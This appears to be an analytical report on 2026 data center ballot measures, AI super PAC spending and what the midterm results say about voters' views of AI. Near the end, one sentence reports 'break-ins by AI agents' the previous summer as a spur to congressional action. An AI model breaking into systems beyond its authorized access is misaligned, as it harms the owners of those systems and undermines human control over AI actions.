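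In Piqua, Ohio, however, voters recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor, for approving a data center for Meta. Each recall passed with at least 70% of the vote, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). A council in a neighboring town might well notice that, even if nobody there has started a petition.

### Whether the opposition is about AI

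WVXU's environment reporter, Isabel Nissley, found that Ohioans worried most about rising electricity bills. They also mentioned noise, pollution, water use, and officials who kept plans secret. Jamil Davis, an organizer in northern Florida, heard about utility bills and data centers at almost every door (Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026)). Huffman was concerned about farmland and told reporters that she does not oppose AI.

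The measures fit these reasons. They limit the use of power, land and water, and a 25-megawatt cap applies equally to data centers that stream films and those that train AI models. None of the types of measure Ballotpedia lists requires AI developers to test models or report incidents. Opinion on the two subjects has also moved separately, since only opposition to data centers rose much between Annenberg's two surveys.

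The New Republic reports that in an exit poll from the midterms, 76% of voters opposed data centers in their community and 57% thought AI and data centers would do more to hurt society than to help it. These figures give a rough idea of how much the two views overlap. At least 33% of voters must have held both, because the figures add up to 133%. At least 19% (76 minus 57) must have opposed a local data center without thinking that the technology does more harm than good. Slade and colleagues give 67% instead of 57% for harm to society, which would change these minimums to 43% and 9%.

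Many opponents of data centers also worry about AI, but their concern may be jobs or privacy rather than the dangers that frontier AI laws address. A vote against a data center is therefore poor evidence of support for safety rules. A pollster could learn more by asking people who voted for a ban to choose their main reason from a list that includes the risks of advanced AI.

### The case for jobs and taxes

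The industry's main argument is economic. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce says data centers added $9.1 billion to the state's economy in 2025 and supported 69,600 jobs, according to WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures*. But the total includes construction jobs, which end when the building is finished, and a small town can learn little about its own share from a statewide figure. The chamber also says that $96.50 of every $100 data centers pay in property tax stays in the local community, but this doesn't count tax a town agrees not to collect. Amazon's planned $2 billion data center in Sunbury, Ohio, could have had property tax breaks for more than 30 years, according to Common Dreams.

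The argument for data centers is stronger in places that have lost an employer or can't pay for their schools. The city manager of Coweta, Oklahoma, told reporters that planned data centers would be "a win for the school district," according to Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* (2026). In Maine, Governor Janet Mills vetoed a statewide moratorium on data center construction because it would have stopped a project at a paper mill that had closed in 2023, eliminating hundreds of jobs. She agreed that a moratorium would otherwise be appropriate. MultiState reports that nobody spoke for or against the project when local officials approved it. Three Maine towns could still vote for their own pauses in November.

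Many voters seem to doubt developers' promises more than they dislike the jobs. In Perry, Ohio, 87% supported a measure that allows developers tax incentives only if they post a bond guaranteeing the jobs and tax revenue they promise.

No reliable total exists for what the industry spent on these votes. Data Center Resistance, a group that opposes the projects, claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to Capital B. That does not match Swartz's account of Harwood, where he says the chamber sent one mailer for each one his group sent. If the national ratio is close to correct, the industry got very little for its money, since it won only in Harwood.

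The industry changed its approach afterward. Brad Tietz of the Data Center Coalition, a trade association, said companies had to gain communities' trust before building anything. Another industry group announced a voluntary pledge to be transparent and to avoid straining local power and water supplies.

### How much the bans slow AI down

People who want AI development to slow down can welcome these votes whatever the voters' reasons, because fewer data centers would mean less computing power for advanced models. The insurer Allianz estimates that 47 gigawatts of planned projects are at risk from Democratic governors who support moratoriums on data center construction, according to The New Republic. These projects may still go ahead.

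The measured effect of local bans is small so far. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 bans had delayed only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, while the industry expected 38 gigawatts to come online by 2027. Even if all three projects were canceled, the loss would equal about 6% of that expected capacity. The count may omit projects that developers abandoned before a town passed a ban, as Smartland may have done.

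The effect is small partly because state law often protects projects that already have permits. National Law Review adds that limits on new construction could make existing data centers more valuable, so the companies that built first may gain from them.

Developers can also go elsewhere. Tietz said the industry had many questions about Ohio's attractiveness, which suggests that some companies will look at other states. Applied Digital considered Fargo before it chose Harwood, ten miles away. A ban slows AI only to the extent that it delays data center capacity or prevents it from being built anywhere. Moving gets harder as more places adopt bans, so 1,000 local bans could have much more than three times the effect of 300. A constitutional amendment that Conserve Ohio wants on the 2027 ballot would prevent developers from choosing another town in the state, but they could still build in a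 neighboring state such as Indiana.

### What brought people out

The local campaigns had two advantages over the campaigns for a pause or a ban on superintelligence. First, people could see how a data center would affect them, because it involved a named company, a particular field and their monthly electricity bill. Second, a few hundred people could force a decision on a data center by petitioning for a city ballot measure, which took 229 signatures in one case, but they can't do this for the release of an AI model.

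There are signs that the visible harm from a data center motivates people even when there is no vote to win, though the two motives are hard to separate. In Cumberland County, New Jersey, hundreds of residents came to meetings about a data center already under construction, according to The New Republic. Warnings about extinction, which most people accept as possible, had not drawn similar crowds to council meetings.

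AI safety groups could try to work with these residents, who have already learned how to organize. But the two groups can want different things from a developer. A developer that pays for its own power plant, keeps the noise down and builds away from houses would satisfy many of the people who voted for limits in November, and could still train the same model.

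## AI money and AI voters in the 2026 midterm elections

The voters who restricted data centers in November 2026 also elected a new Congress. AI companies and their investors had spent tens of millions of dollars on the congressional races, some to promote lighter AI rules and others stricter ones. Candidates who criticized the industry did well, but Democrats did well almost everywhere, so it is hard to tell how much AI affected the results.

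### Two networks and their donors

Leading the Future, a super PAC network, launched in August 2025 and wants light AI rules under a single national standard. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors. The network includes a super PAC for Democrats, Think Big; one for Republicans, American Mission; and a nonprofit, Build American AI. NOTUS (2026) explains that such a nonprofit can run ads about a candidate's record on AI without naming its donors if the ads avoid phrases such as "vote for."

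Public First formed a few months later to oppose it. Its leaders are two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News (2026). CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) counted only $20 million from Anthropic in early July, so the company may have given again after that.

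*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred anyone from spending its money on elections. The condition may make little practical difference, because if Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's public education work, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. From April to June, the nonprofit gave nearly $10 million to its super PAC for Democrats, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

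The two networks disagree less than one might expect from their advertising budgets. Both told CNBC they want some federal rules, and both want to protect children online. They differ most on preemption, though Carson accepts it as part of a comprehensive federal law. Leading the Future even supports the weakened final version of New York's RAISE Act.

Smaller groups also joined in. Guardrails Alliance, which Democratic organizers founded in June with money from tech workers, opposes candidates the industry backs. Innovation Council Action, which wants less regulation, pledged about $100 million, according to The Next Web (2026). Meta's own super PACs concentrate on state elections.

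### Why the totals differ

Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The network spent at least $54 million and had just over $20 million left after the election, so about $66 million is unaccounted for. Some of this was probably money that donors had promised but never paid. NDTV Profit describes the $140 million as "committed," and Brockman backed out of a planned $25 million gift after OpenAI's employees objected.

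Public First says it spent more than $63 million, so the two networks together report about $117 million. But Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, counted only $79 million spent by all AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan. The networks' totals probably include spending that the tracker leaves out, such as issue ads and ads in state races. For example, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million to support Byron Donalds, who won the election for governor of Florida.

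These sums are large for a single issue but small for the election as a whole. Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million.

### Ads about something else

In early 2026, American Mission spent about $372,000 to air an ad in Texas that called the congressional candidate Chris Gober a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior." The ad never mentioned AI directly, and came closest when it said that Gober supported investment in technology to "defeat China," according to The Texas Tribune (2026). In the Illinois primaries, ads paid for by the AI and cryptocurrency industries only occasionally alluded to either one, according to Fortune (2026).

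An ad that praised a candidate for supporting the AI industry would probably have lost votes, since most voters think AI's drawbacks outweigh its benefits. Even an ad for strict AI rules would have used 30 seconds on an issue few primary voters put first. A super PAC that wants a friendly legislator can do better by advertising on whatever issues win votes in that district, since the legislator will know who paid for the ads even if voters don't.

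The results are therefore a poor measure of opinion on AI. Voters who chose Gober because he seemed loyal to Trump were not endorsing a national AI standard, and most of them probably didn't know he was the AI industry's candidate.

### The Bores race

The most expensive fight was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, the state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, to make an example of him. On June 23, Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, by 39.1% to 35% with 85% of the vote counted, according to HR NEWS (2026). John F. Kennedy's grandson Jack Schlossberg came third with 11%.

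AI groups spent more supporting Bores than opposing him, but he lost, which suggests that their money did not decide the race. HR NEWS puts the Public First network's spending on him at $13.2 million, and NDTV Profit puts it at $15 million. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives $19 million, probably because that figure includes other groups that favor regulation.

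But Lasher also had help from outside the AI industry. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him through a super PAC, which brought the spending to elect Lasher or defeat Bores to about $18 million, roughly the same as the spending for Bores. Nadler, Bloomberg and Hochul also endorsed Lasher, and he was expected to win. Those advantages are enough to explain a four-point victory without the attack ads.

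The ads could still have decided the race, because moving about 2 in every 100 voters from Bores to Lasher would account for the whole margin. They could also have helped Bores. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, wrote the day before the vote that his support had grown since Leading the Future began to attack him. The attacks brought him national attention and let him campaign as the man the AI industry feared. However, Public First was advertising for him in the same months, so its ads may have increased his support instead.

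Leading the Future gained little on policy even if its ads did defeat Bores. Lasher promised to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores, and told both companies in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from them. He also supports a moratorium on data center construction, which Bores did not, according to Encode AI. Primary voters had no clear choice between strict and light AI rules, so Bores's defeat is not evidence that they rejected strict ones.

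### How to win 25 primaries without changing any

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, according to CNBC. Two had not yet faced voters, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois had lost. In November, 41 of the 48 candidates the network backed won seats in Congress, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First (NDTV Profit).

Many of Leading the Future's candidates were likely to win anyway. Adam Kovacevich, who leads the trade association Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who rarely lose. Other candidates had Trump's endorsement in a Republican primary, including Jessica Steinmann in Texas (Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026)) and Aaron Flint in Montana (Fox News). In Illinois, Melissa Bean won with $1.1 million from Leading the Future, but cryptocurrency and pro-Israel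 groups had supported her too, according to Common Dreams.

A winning record can mean very little. Suppose three groups each support 28 candidates. The number of victories a group adds is the total change its money makes to its candidates' chances of winning.

| Invented group | Chance of winning without the money | Chance with the money | Expected wins | Share won | Wins added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
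| Backs favorites, and the ads do nothing | 92% | 92% | 25.8 | 92% | 0 |
| Backs favorites, and the ads help a little | 92% | 96% | 26.9 | 96% | 1.1 |
| Backs candidates in even races, and the ads help more | 50% | 60% | 16.8 | 60% | 2.8 |

The group that adds the most victories has the worst record, and the group that adds none wins more than 90% of the time. Chance alone would typically change each of the first two totals by one or two wins, so nobody could use their records to tell those two groups apart. Leading the Future's record fits either row.

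A better test compares results with forecasts made before the election. Citation Needed's *Elections*, a page of White's tracker, lists 20 federal candidates who received direct donations from AI companies and executives in races without AI super PAC spending. Thirteen of them reached a November contest that had a favorite and a known result, and all 13 results were in line with the Cook Political Report's October ratings of congressional races. The donations therefore produced no surprising victories among these candidates, but they may still have been useful to the donors, since Kalla and Broockman's experiment found that congressional offices were more willing to meet people they knew to be donors.

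### The retreat to safe seats

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries and much less on the general election. By October 26, Leading the Future had put $7.4 million into general election races and Public First $1.1 million, according to HR NEWS. Sledge calculated that only 5% of the networks' direct spending, about $3 million, had gone to contested general election races.

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centers and AI. But Leading the Future said it focused on primaries because money does more there to make candidates known and shape their views on AI, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Both explanations could be true, and the network may also have wanted to avoid spending against Democrats who were about to run Congress.

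Among competitive races in November, the network spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. The best figure for the total is $4.8 million, reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). It includes spending by American Mission and by a second super PAC, Building the Future, which has close links to the network. *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* (Daily Caller News Foundation) reports more than $2 million, but counts only American Mission's spending. NDTV Profit's figure of more than $4.1 million may come from an earlier set of filings.

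Graham lost with 46.5% of the vote in a state Trump had won by 18 points. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and campaigned on protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools.

American Mission also spent $590,428 supporting Flint in Montana and more than $500,000 supporting Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, and both lost. Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against Flint, so more AI-related money opposed him than supported him. It also helped defeat Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic incumbent in California, but his opponent, Angela Gonzalez-Torres, was also a Democrat.

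Most Republicans in close races lost, whichever side of the AI fight had supported them. Several Republicans backed by Public First, the network that wants stricter rules, also lost. If voters had mainly been punishing the AI industry's allies, those Republicans should have done better than the ones backed by Leading the Future. Party seems to have mattered more than AI money, though there were too few races to measure the difference precisely.

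### What the exit poll measured

The strongest evidence that AI mattered to voters is the exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centers a "crucial" or "major" factor in their vote for Congress. The research firm SSRS conducted it for seven news organizations, including NBC, CBS and the Associated Press, so the figures that NBC and CBS published come from the same survey and are not independent evidence.

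SSRS planned about 75,000 interviews by phone and online before and during Election Day, and about 25,000 more at polling places in 15 states, according to the Associated Press' *What to know about The AP Voter Poll*. Many of the voters came from random samples of registered voters, and others came from a panel run by the firm Verasight, which recruits some members through online advertising. Verasight (2026) says it supplied 52,414 interviews, about half the planned total. SSRS adjusted the combined data to represent all voters, but such adjustments may not fully correct for online panel members having different views about technology from other voters.

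The 56% combines the 23% who said "crucial" and the 33% who said "major," according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. They say the question was about data centers, but other reports say it asked about AI and data centers together. If it asked about both, someone worried about an electricity bill and someone worried about extinction would have given the same answer. The answer also doesn't show which side a voter was on, since someone who wanted a data center for the jobs could call it a major factor too.

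AI was on many voters' minds, but well behind government corruption and the cost of living. About nine in ten voters called each of those issues a major factor, compared with 56% for AI (CBS News, 2026). Voters could name as many major factors as they liked, and the average voter named more than two of these three.

The exit poll asked voters to choose the country's most important problem. According to early figures in Gândul's *Primele exit-poll-uri de la alegerile din Statele Unite*, 39% chose the economy, 32% the state of democracy and 14% immigration, and the rest chose health care, foreign policy or climate. The six shares add up to 100%, so AI was evidently not on the list, and the question doesn't measure how many voters would have picked it.

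Two other surveys did include AI. The Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Before the June primary, Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters, although its importance had grown the fastest (Rogelberg).

These results are compatible if AI was one of many things voters disliked about the country's direction but rarely the main one. Cygnal's respondents also wanted Democrats to crack down on AI companies and data centers, along with health insurers and drug companies. A legislator could read that as support for AI rules, even from people who voted because of grocery prices.

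If 1% of voters switch from the Republican to the Democrat, the margin changes by 2 points. That would decide a few close seats, but it would not overturn an 18-point Republican lead.

### Separating AI from the national swing

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a 56-seat majority in the Senate. In the exit poll, 38% of voters approved of Trump, and most said his tariffs had hurt the economy and attacking Iran had been the wrong decision (CBS News (2026)). Young voters, Latinos and women backed Democrats, and the party gained among voters who said their finances had worsened. A president's party often loses seats in midterm elections, and these conditions could have produced a large Democratic victory without AI.

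AI's effect is hard to separate from the rest of that swing, as the race in New Jersey's 2nd district shows. Jeff Van Drew, a Republican, won the district by 17 points in 2024 and lost by 3 in 2026 to Zack Mullock, the mayor of Cape May. The Cumberland County data center that had drawn hundreds of residents to meetings was in the district. One of the data center's developers had called Van Drew's support "critical," and its investors had donated to his campaign. He eventually withdrew his public support. Mullock attacked him over the data center.

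Mullock did best in Cumberland County and told The New Republic that his position had helped him there, but he wasn't sure how much it had contributed to his victory. Voters mostly asked him whether he would be a decent human being, and then about the cost of living. The House Democrats' campaign committee also put $1.5 million into the race. His strong result in Cumberland doesn't show how much his position helped, because the county may already have been friendlier to Democrats.

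The district moved 18 points toward the Democrats from Trump's 15-point victory there in 2024. By the same measure, South Carolina moved between 18 and 25 points, since Graham's 46.5% puts the margin between him and Andrews at no more than 7. So a district with a hated data center swung no further than a whole state where no single project was central to the campaign. This comparison is rough, because presidential and congressional candidates differ and Andrews also campaigned on data centers.

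A better comparison would match counties with proposed data centers to similar counties without them. If the Democratic margin rose by 20 points in the first group and 17 in the second, the data centers could account for about 3 points and the national swing could account for the rest. But national news about AI could have moved voters in both groups, and the comparison would not measure that effect.

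Democrats who campaigned on data centers won some of the most prominent races. Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia won governorships after calling for moratoriums on new data centers, and Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after attacking his opponent's votes for data center tax breaks. Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

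That claim goes much too far. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) notes that most Republicans in the exit poll opposed having a data center in their area but still voted for Republican candidates. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, announced a halt to new data center permits but still lost to Hinojosa. Voters may not have believed him, because Hinojosa called it a pause "in name only" and the state kept issuing some permits. But Brown and Hinojosa also ran in states where voters were angry about prices.

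Climate Power, a clean energy advocacy group, says a Hart Research poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in contested areas (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026)). A lead on an issue may gain a party few votes if the people who prefer its position were going to support that party anyway.

Scott Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado, who both wrote state AI bills, also won House seats with Public First's help. Wiener's San Francisco district would almost certainly have elected a Democrat anyway. Rutinel made his work on AI laws central to his campaign, so his victory shows that a candidate can do that and win, though not that he won because of it.

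### Fear of money and fear of voters

Spending can change what legislators do without changing who wins. White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one new member from Manhattan would have little influence on AI law, and that the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates. A legislator who saw $8 million of attack ads against Bores might quietly decide not to write an AI bill.

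The cryptocurrency industry seems to have managed this in 2024. Its super PAC, Fairshake, spent heavily for and against candidates of both parties, and Congress then passed a law on stablecoins, a type of digital currency. But few voters had strong opinions about cryptocurrency, so politicians could please the industry with little risk of upsetting voters, whereas pleasing the AI industry risks annoying most of the electorate. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collaborative told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of voters than of the industry's money.

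Legislators' actions after the Bores race mostly support him. Within three months, Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, and Sanders and Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence. However, nobody can count the bills that legislators were too frightened to write. Researchers could look for this effect by checking whether members who faced a difficult primary stopped sponsoring AI bills after June while other members continued.

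Candidates' gratitude for campaign spending also seems to be an unreliable source of influence. After Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Donalds, he came out in favor of state AI regulations that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000 in support, stressed the need to preserve American innovation, but he may have already held that view, which could be why the network chose him. Similarly, Public First supported Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who had already introduced a bill on nuclear risks from AI, so her future votes for AI safety won't prove that its money influenced her.

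The industry's money could still help block bills. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. If a few senators in the middle are willing to delay a vote or insist on a weaker text, the network doesn't need to frighten a majority of Congress.

The donors have become less confident. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Ron Conway, an investor who had funded the network's Democratic arm, said he would not give again. Leading the Future still plans to spend in the 2028 elections.

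### What the new majority has promised

The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, so Democrats have mostly made promises. Casar said on election night that protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" must be a top priority for the House majority. Senator Ed Markey promised many subpoenas for technology executives. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats also plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

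Democrats in Congress have not agreed on which committee should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, declined to rule out a special House panel on AI. By November, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea because it would take subjects away from their own committees. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has not said whether he supports a joint committee.

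In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and advise Congress when AI systems malfunction. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors. The election may have encouraged both efforts, but the summer's break-ins by AI agents had already given members a reason to act.

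The election changed the prospects for investigations more than for laws. A committee can question executives without 60 votes in the Senate or Trump's signature, and a Democratic chair can choose to do so when a Republican chair would not. Democrats now hold 30 governorships and fully control six more state governments than before the election. Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on data center construction in Texas, which was expected to supply about a quarter of the new American data center capacity due by 2030.
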